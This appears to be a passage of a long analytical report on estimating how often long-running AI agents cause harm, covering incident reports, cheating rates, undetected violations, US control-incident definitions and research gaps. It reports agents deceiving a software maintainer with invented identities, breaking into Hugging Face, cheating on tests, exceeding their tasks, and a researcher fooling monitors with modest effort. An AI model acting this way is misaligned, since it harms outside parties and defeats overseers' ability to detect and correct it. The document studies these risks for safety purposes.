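METR also considered whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents these companies used internally in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

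### The UK tests and the attack on Hugging Face

*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent engaging in sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

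The rate of 8 percent (10 of 122 runs) is not the failure rate of any product, because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its task. But some agents exceeded their task even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real.

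The share of runs with an unsanctioned action varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in 44 runs. If AISI divided those runs evenly, each model had about nine, and finding no such actions in nine runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 28 percent.

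The runs were not independent, although even these figures assume they were. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and reused. A run could therefore go wrong partly because an earlier one had. The company with the server agent would have the same problem if it tested 59 copies that could leave notes for each other.

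AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. It had no monitor for watching the evaluation as it ran, and has since begun to introduce one.

Earlier that month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

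### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

To estimate a hazard rate, the company needs the number of serious violations and the exposure in which they occurred. Incident reports supply part of the first number and usually none of the second. If a system has a constant hazard rate λ over an exposure *E*, and somebody notices each violation with probability *d*, the expected number of reported violations is

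$$N=\lambda E d.$$

We can't calculate a hazard rate from METR's 44 incidents without knowing how much work the agents did and what share of violations observers noticed. Suppose all 44 were serious violations and observers missed none. If they came from 1,000 agent-years of work, the hazard rate would be about 0.044 per year, just below the company's limit of 0.0513, but if they came from 10 agent-years, it would be 4.4 per year. If observers noticed only one violation in ten, both rates would be ten times higher.

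Tests with a known number of runs can measure how often agents misbehave. AISI measured how often five models cheated in simulated cyberattacks and found rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* notes that these are lower limits, because the automated monitor may have missed cases. When asked, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was not a reliable way to find the missed cases.

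A model's cheating rate on one test may not apply to another. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, introduced the benchmark CheatBench. Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 percent on it, the lowest of the models compared, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1 percent for the same model on its own tests. Both figures could be right, since some tasks offer more incentive or opportunity to cheat than others.

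For a few incidents outside these benchmarks, there is partial information about how many runs they came from. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays an article, sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, that mentions a laboratory reporting six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. If each evaluation counted as one of the server agent's jobs, and each incident as a serious violation, the agent would have a 57 percent chance of at least one violation in its 20,000 jobs a year. The comparison is very loose, since an evaluation can last minutes or days and may push an agent much harder than routine maintenance does. It does suggest that an incident rate that sounds tiny can still be far too high for a year of unattended work.

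The same article gives a rough idea of how much agents do in ordinary use. BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents asked to run over four weeks, in response to about 132,000 requests from people, or nearly ten commands per request. At ten commands per job, the server agent would take more than six years to issue that many. But the coding agents worked in short bursts, each following a person's request. Some requests probably belonged to the same session, so the runs may have been longer than ten commands, and a few may have been much longer than the average. Even so, a clean record from this kind of use would mostly be evidence about short stretches of work.

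A useful denominator would therefore separate hours of exposure by how long each run had already lasted. If agents had logged a million hours in total but only 200 came after the first week of a run, an estimate of the risk in later weeks would apply the rule of three to those 200 hours.

### Incidents that nobody notices

Even with good records of exposure, some incidents would go undetected. OpenAI was slow to recognize the Hugging Face attack, and there have been similar delays in other cases. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga writes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach involving its Gemini model.

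Delays like these make recent records look better than they are. If every serious violation took 72 days to come to light, a year without a known violation would be evidence only about the first 293 days. The company would not know until mid-March whether the server agent had committed a serious violation in December.

Counts of incidents also differ by source. The Mitiga executive writes that four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, while his own tally is probably above 80. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in a high number, while the AI companies have an interest in a low one. About half of the disclosed cases affected an outside party, who may notice something the developer has missed. If a violation is confined to a company's own servers, no outside party is there to notice it.

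To test how hard it would be for an agent to avoid detection, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had read those too. METR therefore thinks that current models, which need to reason in writing to do hard tasks, would find it very difficult to do the same. This protection works only if the written reasoning continues to accurately reflect what the model is doing.

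A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that agents misbehave less or that monitors catch less of what they do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so obvious, since more serious misbehaviour would probably be visible too. It warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring *d* directly, for example by having people secretly stage harmless violations and counting how many the monitors catch. Even that would measure only how well monitors catch the kinds of violations that people think to stage.

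After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably in investigations led by independent researchers. Investigators would ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies cooperated and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and search the training data. Such an investigation could take months and would still not show how often such incidents happen. But it might establish a cause, which would help the server agent's owner more than another entry in a list of incidents, because the owner could check for the same cause.

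### What US agencies count as a control incident

Organisations can combine their records only if they count the same things. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) proposed a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, so the document covers present-day agents.

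An SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them to take, and those actions compromise policies, controls or security measures. These measures may be explicit or implicit, and the operator uses them to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. The incident may happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

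A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent can also cause a control incident without any cyberattack, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving a machine without permission.

A control incident also differs from a serious violation. The term covers some actions that risk no major harm, such as OpenAI's model submitting its contest entry, but excludes some disasters. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a staff request, and the server agent might obey it by deleting the customer records. The agencies treat the deletion as instructed, because an adversary directed it, so it would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. It is still a serious violation,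 because the owner never authorised it. An agent could therefore have no control incidents all year and still fail to meet its guarantee.

This exclusion makes sense for a developer that wants to know whether its model departs from instructions on its own. It can be hard to apply, because investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved. The Mitiga executive objects that it also creates a blind spot for companies that only use agents or are harmed by them. For the owner of the server agent, the simplest solution is to record every unauthorised action and classify the causes later.

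The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The command that timed out during OpenAI's replay would probably qualify. Near-misses are useful statistically because they should be more common than incidents. If the server agent attempted a forbidden deletion twice in January and 20 times in June, and the gate refused every request, the increase would warn the owner of a problem that would not show up in a count of successful deletions.

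The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, and designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Organisations should also share information about control incidents and near-misses with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Because reporting is voluntary, an organisation that reports nothing may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided not to share them.

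On 2 November, NIST published a report on a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Workshop participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST also plans to examine what organisations should share about incidents. If they also shared their agents' operating hours, broken down by how long each run had lasted, researchers could begin to estimate how the rate of reported incidents changes over a long run.

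## Counts of papers, tests and funding: how much long-horizon safety is studied

Several recent surveys describe the safety of long-running AI agents as a gap in research. One way to check this is to count papers, tests or funding by topic. The result depends heavily on how the work is classified, because a paper about an agent that forgets its instructions could count as work on memory, reliability or safety.

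### The Horizon Gap survey

*The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, contains the most direct count. They searched arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, for work on long-horizon language-model agents from January 2024 to July 2026, and sorted it into six categories. The "foundations, limits and safety" category covers theories of why agents fail on long tasks, how reliability changes with length, and how people can oversee agents that run for a long time. The first search produced 1,419 relevant papers, and only 10 of them (0.7 percent) fell into this category. A second search, aimed mainly at this category, added 93 more. These are the final totals:

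| Category | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of category posted in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Execution and recovery from errors | 584 | 38% | 45% |
| Memory and context | 397 | 26% | 72% |
| Planning | 182 | 12% | 27% |
| Training | 167 | 11% | 62% |
| Evaluation | 114 | 7% | 58% |
| Foundations, limits and safety | 103 | 7% | 77% |

A second look made the category ten times larger, so the original figure of 10 reflects the first search more than the field. The first search used eight queries, none about safety or oversight: long-horizon tasks, planning, memory, reinforcement learning, benchmarks, groups of agents, error accumulation and reliability, and self-correction. It also left out arXiv's cryptography and security section, where many papers on attacks against agents belong. A filter then removed any paper whose title and abstract contained no words from a topic list that included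 "planning", "memory" and "orchestration".

The search terms can't explain everything, because one query covered error accumulation and reliability, yet few of the papers it found can have ended up in this category. Each paper could also have only one label, so a test of reliability might go under evaluation, and a method for correcting errors under execution, which includes 245 papers on recovery.

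The same rule spreads the work on safety across several sections. Chen and colleagues' section on evaluation covers a benchmark of harmful behaviour by computer-using agents, and their section on memory covers attacks that plant instructions in an agent's memory. Some of the work in their safety section has little to do with long runs, such as a study that tested whether models lie in the party game Werewolf and another that had a hierarchy of agents check each other's medical work. The figure of 103 therefore leaves out some papers on long-horizon safety and includes others about something else.

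The survey can't establish what share of the literature is about safety either. Chen and colleagues took at most 250 results per query, and the eight queries returned exactly 2,000, so every query reached the limit. If arXiv had 5,000 papers on agent memory and 300 on self-correction, each query would still have contributed 250. The limit therefore undercounts popular topics, which makes safety's share look too big. The first search also had no safety query, which makes the share look too small, and the second search only partly corrects that.

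Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to papers, if the first search finds $n_1$ papers on a topic, the second finds $n_2$, and *m* papers appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose the second search had found five of the original ten papers as well as the 93 new ones. Finding half of the known papers would suggest that the search found about half of all the papers, so its 98 papers would imply a total of about 196. Chen and colleagues give only the number of new papers, so readers can't make this estimate. It would be rough in any case because ten is a small sample, and two searches of the same website tend to miss the same papers, which makes the estimate too low.

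One person classified all the papers, mostly with keyword rules. They re-checked 85 decisions to keep or exclude a paper and estimated that about one in twenty was wrong. They did not check whether papers were in the right category, which matters more here. If a second person independently sorted a sample, comparing the results would show how far the count of 103 depends on one person's judgement.

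The survey also omits work that appears only in blog posts, technical reports or a company's internal documents. This is a serious omission for long-horizon safety, because much of the evidence from real long runs is published that way. OpenAI described the failures of its long-running model on its website, and METR and the UK's AI Security Institute published their incident collections as reports. Chen and colleagues also excluded classical robotics and reinforcement learning, so the survey probably leaves out most of the work on supermartingale certificates, which can bound the risk for unlimited time.

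The category seems to be growing quickly. If 77 percent of its papers date from 2026, about 79 appeared in the first seven months of that year, compared with about 24 in the previous two years combined. However, the second search favoured recent papers, so Chen and colleagues left its results out of their own growth chart.

### How far the tests reach

The length of the tests is a better measure of how much long-horizon safety is studied than the number of papers, because a paper can be about long-running agents without running one for long. The longest tasks in METR's original suite take a person about 30 hours, which is long for a benchmark but less than 1% of the 8,760 hours in a year.

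Most other benchmarks don't make clear how long their tasks are. Chen and colleagues checked about fifteen well-known ones and concluded that only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, clearly states how long people take at each level of difficulty, though the count depends on what they accepted as a clear statement. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, gives only a range of "hours to days". Without measured human times, nobody can place a benchmark's results on METR's scale or check whether failures become more common as tasks get longer.

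Few benchmarks test what an agent carries over from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers on such benchmarks, compared with 397 on memory and context. This comparison is more reliable than the count of safety papers because the first search had queries for both memory and benchmarks. SWE-Bench-CL, for example, arranges programming problems from the same project in chronological order, so an agent can apply what it learned from earlier problems to later ones, and measures whether the agent learns and forgets. A safety version for the server agent could use the same design but count unauthorised deletions as the agent's notes build up.

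Most experiments that measure unsafe behaviour are short. The longest goal-drift runs equal about nine hours of the server agent's work, and the "long" histories in the GHOST experiment equal only about half an hour of it. Vending-Bench runs for much longer but measures profit rather than harm. *Emergence World* counted crimes over 15 days.

Short-term reliability has far more tests than long-term safety, but many of them are poor. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real problems in public software projects. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of fixes that passed its tests. In 33 percent of them, the solution was already in the problem report or its comments, and another 31 percent passed only because the tests were too weak. Removing both kinds cut one leading system's score from 12.5 percent to 4 percent. Another study found that τ-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, counted empty responses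 as successes, so a high pass^k on it doesn't establish that an agent is reliable.

Developers also do little testing of the model, the least predictable part of an agent. Chen and colleagues cite a study of 39 open-source agent frameworks and 439 applications, in which more than 70 percent of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, less than 5 percent into the model's planning, and less than 1 percent into prompts. Developers therefore neglect long runs partly because they neglect the model's behaviour in runs of any length.

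*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* includes long runs in its agenda for future reliability research, where "Long-Horizon and Stateful Reliability" is one of eight topics. A stateful agent's behaviour depends on what has happened before, as the server agent's does.

### What surveys of agent security conclude

Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, put long-horizon security first in a list of seven open challenges. They want researchers to measure whether agents stay safe through interruptions and changes in their subgoals or surroundings, and to find better ways to detect hidden misbehaviour. In earlier research, some models trained to deceive kept the behaviour through standard safety training and showed it only in response to a particular trigger. A short audit that doesn't include the trigger would miss the deception.

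In *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, Xu and Chen (2026) write that most security benchmarks cover a single exchange or a short task. They point out that an attack on an agent's memory may have no visible effect at first, so a defence can pass a short test and fail later. They sorted 19 representative studies by the part of the agent involved, and found that 13 concerned inputs or tools and only 2 concerned stored state, which includes memory.

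Xu and Chen chose the 19 studies themselves, so the proportions partly reflect their choices. They counted two studies under stored state, but one of these, *Generative Agents*, is a simulation of human behaviour rather than a study of attacks. They also linked two of the studies they counted under inputs to stored state. Including those two brings the stored-state total to four of 19, or three without *Generative Agents*.

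Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point out that nobody can test every long run, because the number of possible command sequences multiplies with each step. They suggest testing sequences already known to be dangerous, measuring the time until the first violation, and reporting how violation rates change with the length of the run. The last two would provide the data needed to estimate a hazard rate.

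Their own advice on when to release an agent shows how easily standards designed for short tests can be applied to long-term use. They suggest, for example, a limit of 0.1 percent on the rate of catastrophic events in simulated tests. If the server agent had that rate for each job, its owner should expect 20 catastrophes a year. To meet the company's guarantee, the average risk per job has to be nearly 400 times lower.

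The agreement between these three surveys is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be. The surveys draw on overlapping literature, including the same benchmark, AgentDojo, and survey writers are expected to identify gaps. Still, the writers have read widely in the field, and their view that most security tests are short fits the evidence on test lengths.

Companies' public documents show a similar imbalance. According to Chen and colleagues, the AI Agent Index, a public database of agents in use, found that developers describe their agents' abilities and applications far more thoroughly than their safety practices. This comparison covers only what developers disclose, and a developer might test an agent for months without publishing anything about it.

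### Evidence against the claim

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) found a broad range of AI safety research. They began with 2,783 papers, mostly from two databases of peer-reviewed work, and selected 383 that addressed safety problems of general relevance. The most common of the eight types of risk they identified was noise and outliers, which covers problems such as a classifier that fails on corrupted images. Others included lack of monitoring, poorly specified requirements and adversarial attacks.

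Their review does a good job of correcting the impression that AI safety is mainly about human extinction. They also argue that dividing safety research into near-term and long-term work oversimplifies it, because some problems belong to both. One is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Much of the research they reviewed, including methods for keeping a learning system within fixed limits, could help an agent that runs for a year.

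The review sorts papers by risk and method rather than by duration, so it provides much less evidence on whether researchers have neglected long runs. Its two rarest types of risk are among the closest to the server agent's problems. The rarest, undesirable behaviour, includes agents that modify themselves, tamper with their own rewards or resist correction. The second rarest concerns conditions that change over time. About a tenth of the papers contained theoretical algorithms with proofs, while the algorithms that researchers had tested in practice often lacked them.

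Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023, before most of the research on language-model agents existed. They also left out most preprints and all forum discussions. Theoretical work on goal-directed agents and their successors often appears there, so their review probably undercounts it.

The papers from 2026 are stronger evidence against the claim. In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) write that evidence on long-horizon safety now appears in conference proceedings as well as preprints. They list AgentLAB, which tests agents against attacks that shift their objectives or poison their memory, and MT-AgentRisk, which tests harmful use of tools over several exchanges. Among the preprints, ATBench and HINTBench examine whole trajectories and failures that no attacker provoked. SafetyDrift predicts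 the risk of a violation from what has accumulated in the run so far, which is close to estimating a hazard rate that depends on the agent's history.

This is a substantial body of work for a subject said to be neglected, and it adds to the experiments on goal drift, lost rules and self-evolving agents. In these papers, though, "long-horizon" can mean many steps or exchanges rather than a long time. They fill part of the gap that Xu and Chen describe between single exchanges and longer tasks, but a year of continuous work is a separate problem.

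Funding is even harder to sort by topic than papers. The UK's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, for example, could count as long-horizon safety, software verification or cybersecurity. Anyone calculating a total for the field would have to make a similar decision about every grant.

### Which version of the claim the data support

More than a few researchers now study the safety of long-running agents. Chen and colleagues found about a hundred papers on the subject or close to it, most of them from 2026, and their search missed others.

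Researchers probably pay much more attention to making agents capable of long tasks than to keeping them safe during those tasks. The other five categories in *The Horizon Gap* contain 14 times as many papers as the safety category. This ratio is not very reliable, because a tenfold undercount has already occurred once. But the limit on search results also lowered the counts for the other categories, and a more thorough search would probably raise those too.

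None of these counts directly compares how much long-horizon safety and short-term reliability are studied. *The Horizon Gap* compares safety with other research on long tasks, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did not record the length of tests. A direct comparison would require sampling papers on both subjects and recording each paper's longest run, its number of independent runs and whether the researchers measured harm. For now, the best support for the claim that long-horizon safety is studied less is the judgement of the survey authors and the short length of the tests.

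The data most clearly support the narrower claim that researchers rarely watch agents for weeks or months and count the harm the agents do. More papers would not necessarily change this. A hundred new nine-hour experiments would double the literature, but the server agent's owner would still know almost nothing about the agent's eleventh month of operation.

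## Explanations for the gap in research

Researchers rarely watch agents for months and count the harms they cause, and they publish far more on making agents capable of long tasks than on keeping them safe during those tasks. The best-supported explanations are that the subject is new and that developers replace models quickly. There is weaker evidence that harm is hard to label, that outsiders have too little access, and that long runs cost too much. The evidence is weakest for commercial and academic incentives, and for a deliberate choice to prioritize present harms. But the two best-supported explanations also apply to research on capability, so they can't explain why safety gets less attention than capability.

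### The subject is new

Until recently, few AI agents could do enough on their own to be worth leaving running. Kwa and colleagues estimated that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 320 minutes (95% confidence interval 170 to 729) for Claude Opus 4.5. METR has since corrected a mistake that affected these measurements. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was at least 16 hours, the most its tasks could reliably measure.

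An agent can run for longer than its time horizon, and somebody could have left GPT-4 running for a month, but older agents tended to stop early. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and found that it had given up too soon in 16 of them. An agent that gives up after ten minutes may be useless, but it has little opportunity to cause the harm that could occur weeks into a run.

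Long autonomous work may be even newer than METR's figures suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. If he is right, safety researchers have had even less long-running work to observe.

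Most of the papers that *The Horizon Gap* classified under safety date from 2026, which fits this explanation. But the survey found far more papers on memory, planning and execution for the same new agents. Long runs of weak agents can also be worth studying. Vending-Bench exposed failures in runs of more than 20 million tokens in 2025, when the best time horizons were a few hours.

The subject's novelty mainly explains why there was so little research before 2026. This cause is temporary, although the subject may keep changing as agents take on longer work.

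### Developers replace models quickly

By the time a year-long study finishes, its results may no longer be useful to most buyers. METR added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to its public tracker between 4 February and 10 April 2026, and listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. By December, the latest frontier model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *AI #197* by the blogger thezvi. A year-long test of GPT-5.2 started in February would still have had two months to go.

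Capability can change a great deal in that time. METR's new estimates imply that time horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onwards, but about every 89 days from 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 and the faster rate by 17. By the time a study establishes how often an agent causes harm during tasks that take an afternoon, companies might therefore be giving its successors tasks that take a week.

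Older models can also become unavailable. When METR revised its set of tasks, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. For two OpenAI models, it relied on runs from before OpenAI withdrew them. Kwa and colleagues couldn't test the original GPT-3 either, so they used a model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. Such a substitution adds some uncertainty to a short test, but if a model disappears in the seventh month of a year-long run, replacing it changes the system under test.

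Akkil and colleagues warn that *Emergence World* can be repeated with the same models only while companies continue to offer them. They promise to name the closest successor to any model that is withdrawn. Another team could then run a similar experiment, but any difference in the results could come from the new model.

Model turnover is less of an obstacle for developers, who can keep running models they no longer sell. Outside researchers can do the same with open-weight models, which anyone may download. Some findings also still apply after a model is replaced, such as that a summary can leave out a safety rule. A study can also examine the replacement itself, since a company that switches its server agent to a new model needs to know what happens when that model works from its predecessor's notes.

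The problem will probably last as long as developers compete to release better models. It makes a long test of any one model less valuable, but it affects tests of long-run profit or productivity as much as tests of harm.

### Late harm is hard to label

A program can check whether software passes its tests or an equation has the right solution, but writing one that recognises every kind of harm is much harder. Kwa and colleagues could score all their tasks automatically. METR still has several people review runs that might have involved cheating, which is partly why measuring a model's time horizon usually takes at least one or two weeks.

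*Emergence World* shows how much harder it is to label misconduct. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the agents' actions for deception, then checked each action it flagged against records of money, votes and events. Of the 81 actions flagged in the five towns, they confirmed 50 as deception, including 11 that were part of experiments the agents had announced. Another 14 were false alarms, some of them true reports of another agent's theft or arson, and the researchers could not verify the remaining 17. They had a database of everything that happened in the towns, which the owner of a real agent would rarely have.

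Whether some acts count as misconduct also depends on what happens later. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. A check of the records confirmed only two such trades across all five towns, and in one, the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the money. Counting offers would therefore give a very different total from counting completed trades. Both totals would be correct, but they would support different claims about safety.

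For the server agent, labelling could be harder still. Suppose the agent wrongly notes in March that an old disk is empty, then relies on that note in August and erases the only copy of some customer records. A reviewer who judged each job separately would approve the March job and blame the August one. To find the cause, someone would have to trace the mistake through five months of notes.

False alarms would also be a burden. Suppose 59 copies each handle 20,000 jobs in a year, and a monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. People would have to review about 11,800 jobs, which would take nearly 2,000 hours at ten minutes each. That is still less than the 2,529 hours of human attempts that Kwa and colleagues used to time their tasks.

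The need for automatic scoring seems to influence where AI improves fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had prioritised these fields, and correct answers in them are easy to verify automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, so tasks that a program can score suit it well. Safety researchers may also favour outcomes they can score, but Epoch AI's finding is about capabilities and doesn't establish this.

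Automatic scoring is becoming less useful even in capability research. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one of METR's newer tasks, models had to design an evaluation, and METR's staff judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

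Unlike novelty and turnover, the difficulty of labelling harm explains why a researcher might run a long test and measure only profit or completed work. But it doesn't explain why there are so few long tests for obvious harm, because a short program could check every hour whether the last copy of a company's customer records still exists. Labelling is likely to remain difficult for harms that take judgement to identify, but this difficulty is likely to matter much less for harms that leave a clear record.

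### Outsiders see less than developers

Developers can watch a model for months before anyone else can use it. OpenAI's staff saw the failures of its long-running model before outsiders knew about them, and academics who wanted to study the model's behaviour over long runs had to rely on the cases OpenAI chose to publish.

Even evaluators with unusual access can't always publish what they find. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI had accelerated the company's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

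METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help its competitors make faster progress. That is a plausible commercial reason, but readers still can't check the evidence.

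Access also affected one of the estimates. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure from the company's own index was 1.9, and that METR attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is small, well within the uncertainty, and concerns the speed of progress rather than safety, but it shows that outsiders' measurements can lag behind what a developer already knows.

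The restrictions can change. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), all four companies let METR read the unedited reasoning of their most capable internal models. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies withheld nothing important to METR's conclusions. According to thezvi, OpenAI has since agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. But METR's assessment lasted only four weeks, so METR could not have followed a single agent for months.

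Unequal access explains why independent researchers know little about the newest agents, but not why developers' own tests were too short. OpenAI could test its long-running model as it liked, yet its pre-deployment evaluations missed failures that the company found later. It concluded that evaluations should last as long as runs in real use. Outsiders can also run long tests on public models, as Akkil and colleagues did. Whether access stays unequal depends on what companies agree to and what governments require.

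### Long runs cost money and time

*Emergence World* provides direct evidence that cost can limit what long experiments show. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days, so Akkil and colleagues chose "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models for efficiency. They warn that the companies' flagship models might behave differently, so the results may not apply to the most capable agents.

The cost of a year-long test depends mostly on how busy the agent is. The server agent produces about 5,000 tokens per job, but a provider also charges for the history that the model rereads at each step. Suppose each job takes ten commands and the model reads 10,000 tokens before each one. The model would then read 100,000 tokens per job and two billion per year. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, one copy would cost $4,000 a year, and 59 copies would cost $236,000.

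A research agent might cost far more. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. Running 59 copies at that rate every day for a year would cost about $52 million, which most university laboratories couldn't afford. But 59 typical OpenAI researchers would use the same amount in a year at the October rate, so cost alone can't explain why a large developer hasn't run such a test.

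Keeping the test running may be as difficult as paying for it. METR measures a time horizon from about 1,000 runs, which should take about a day, but it often has to restart them because the test equipment or a task breaks. If a year-long test had the same problem, and each copy faced a fault once every 100 days on average, the chance that a copy would get through the year without a fault would be

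$$e^{-365/100}\approx 0.026.$$

Only one or two of the 59 copies would finish without interruption. The researchers could save each agent's notes and resume after a fault, but they would have to make sure the restart did not remove the problem they were looking for, as it would have on the Patriot.

A safety test takes less work than a capability test in one respect, because it can count deleted records, for example, without anyone knowing how long a person would take to do the task. Placing a year-long task on METR's scale requires knowing that time. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

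If prices fall, a given amount of agent work should become easier to afford, but OpenAI's growing use of agents suggests that researchers may respond by giving them more to do. Time will remain a constraint because a year-long test takes a year regardless of budget.

### Incentives may favour short tests

Short tests suit companies that want to sell a new model. A company can report a high score on launch day, and buyers can compare it with other models' scores on a leaderboard. A year-long safety test would delay the launch or finish long after it. Academic researchers may also favor short tests, because someone who needs to publish within a year can complete many nine-hour experiments but at most one year-long run, which might record no violations.

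METR's work is a reason not to put too much weight on commercial incentives. METR is a non-profit with no model to sell, yet its best-known measure also uses self-contained tasks that a program can score, because such tasks are easier to repeat and compare. An academic laboratory could prefer them for the same reasons, even if nobody on its staff cared about leaderboards or publication.

Companies also have a commercial reason to prevent late failures, because customers are unlikely to keep paying for a server agent that deletes their records months after deployment. But this incentive may come too late, because a rare failure does little damage to sales until it happens, while a delayed launch costs money immediately.

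An obvious failure can change a company's priorities. OpenAI reports that recorded staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, with growth picking up significantly after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident in July. No other major research area had a larger absolute increase. This suggests that commercial pressure does not always displace safety work, although the figure covers every kind of safety work and comes from the company itself.

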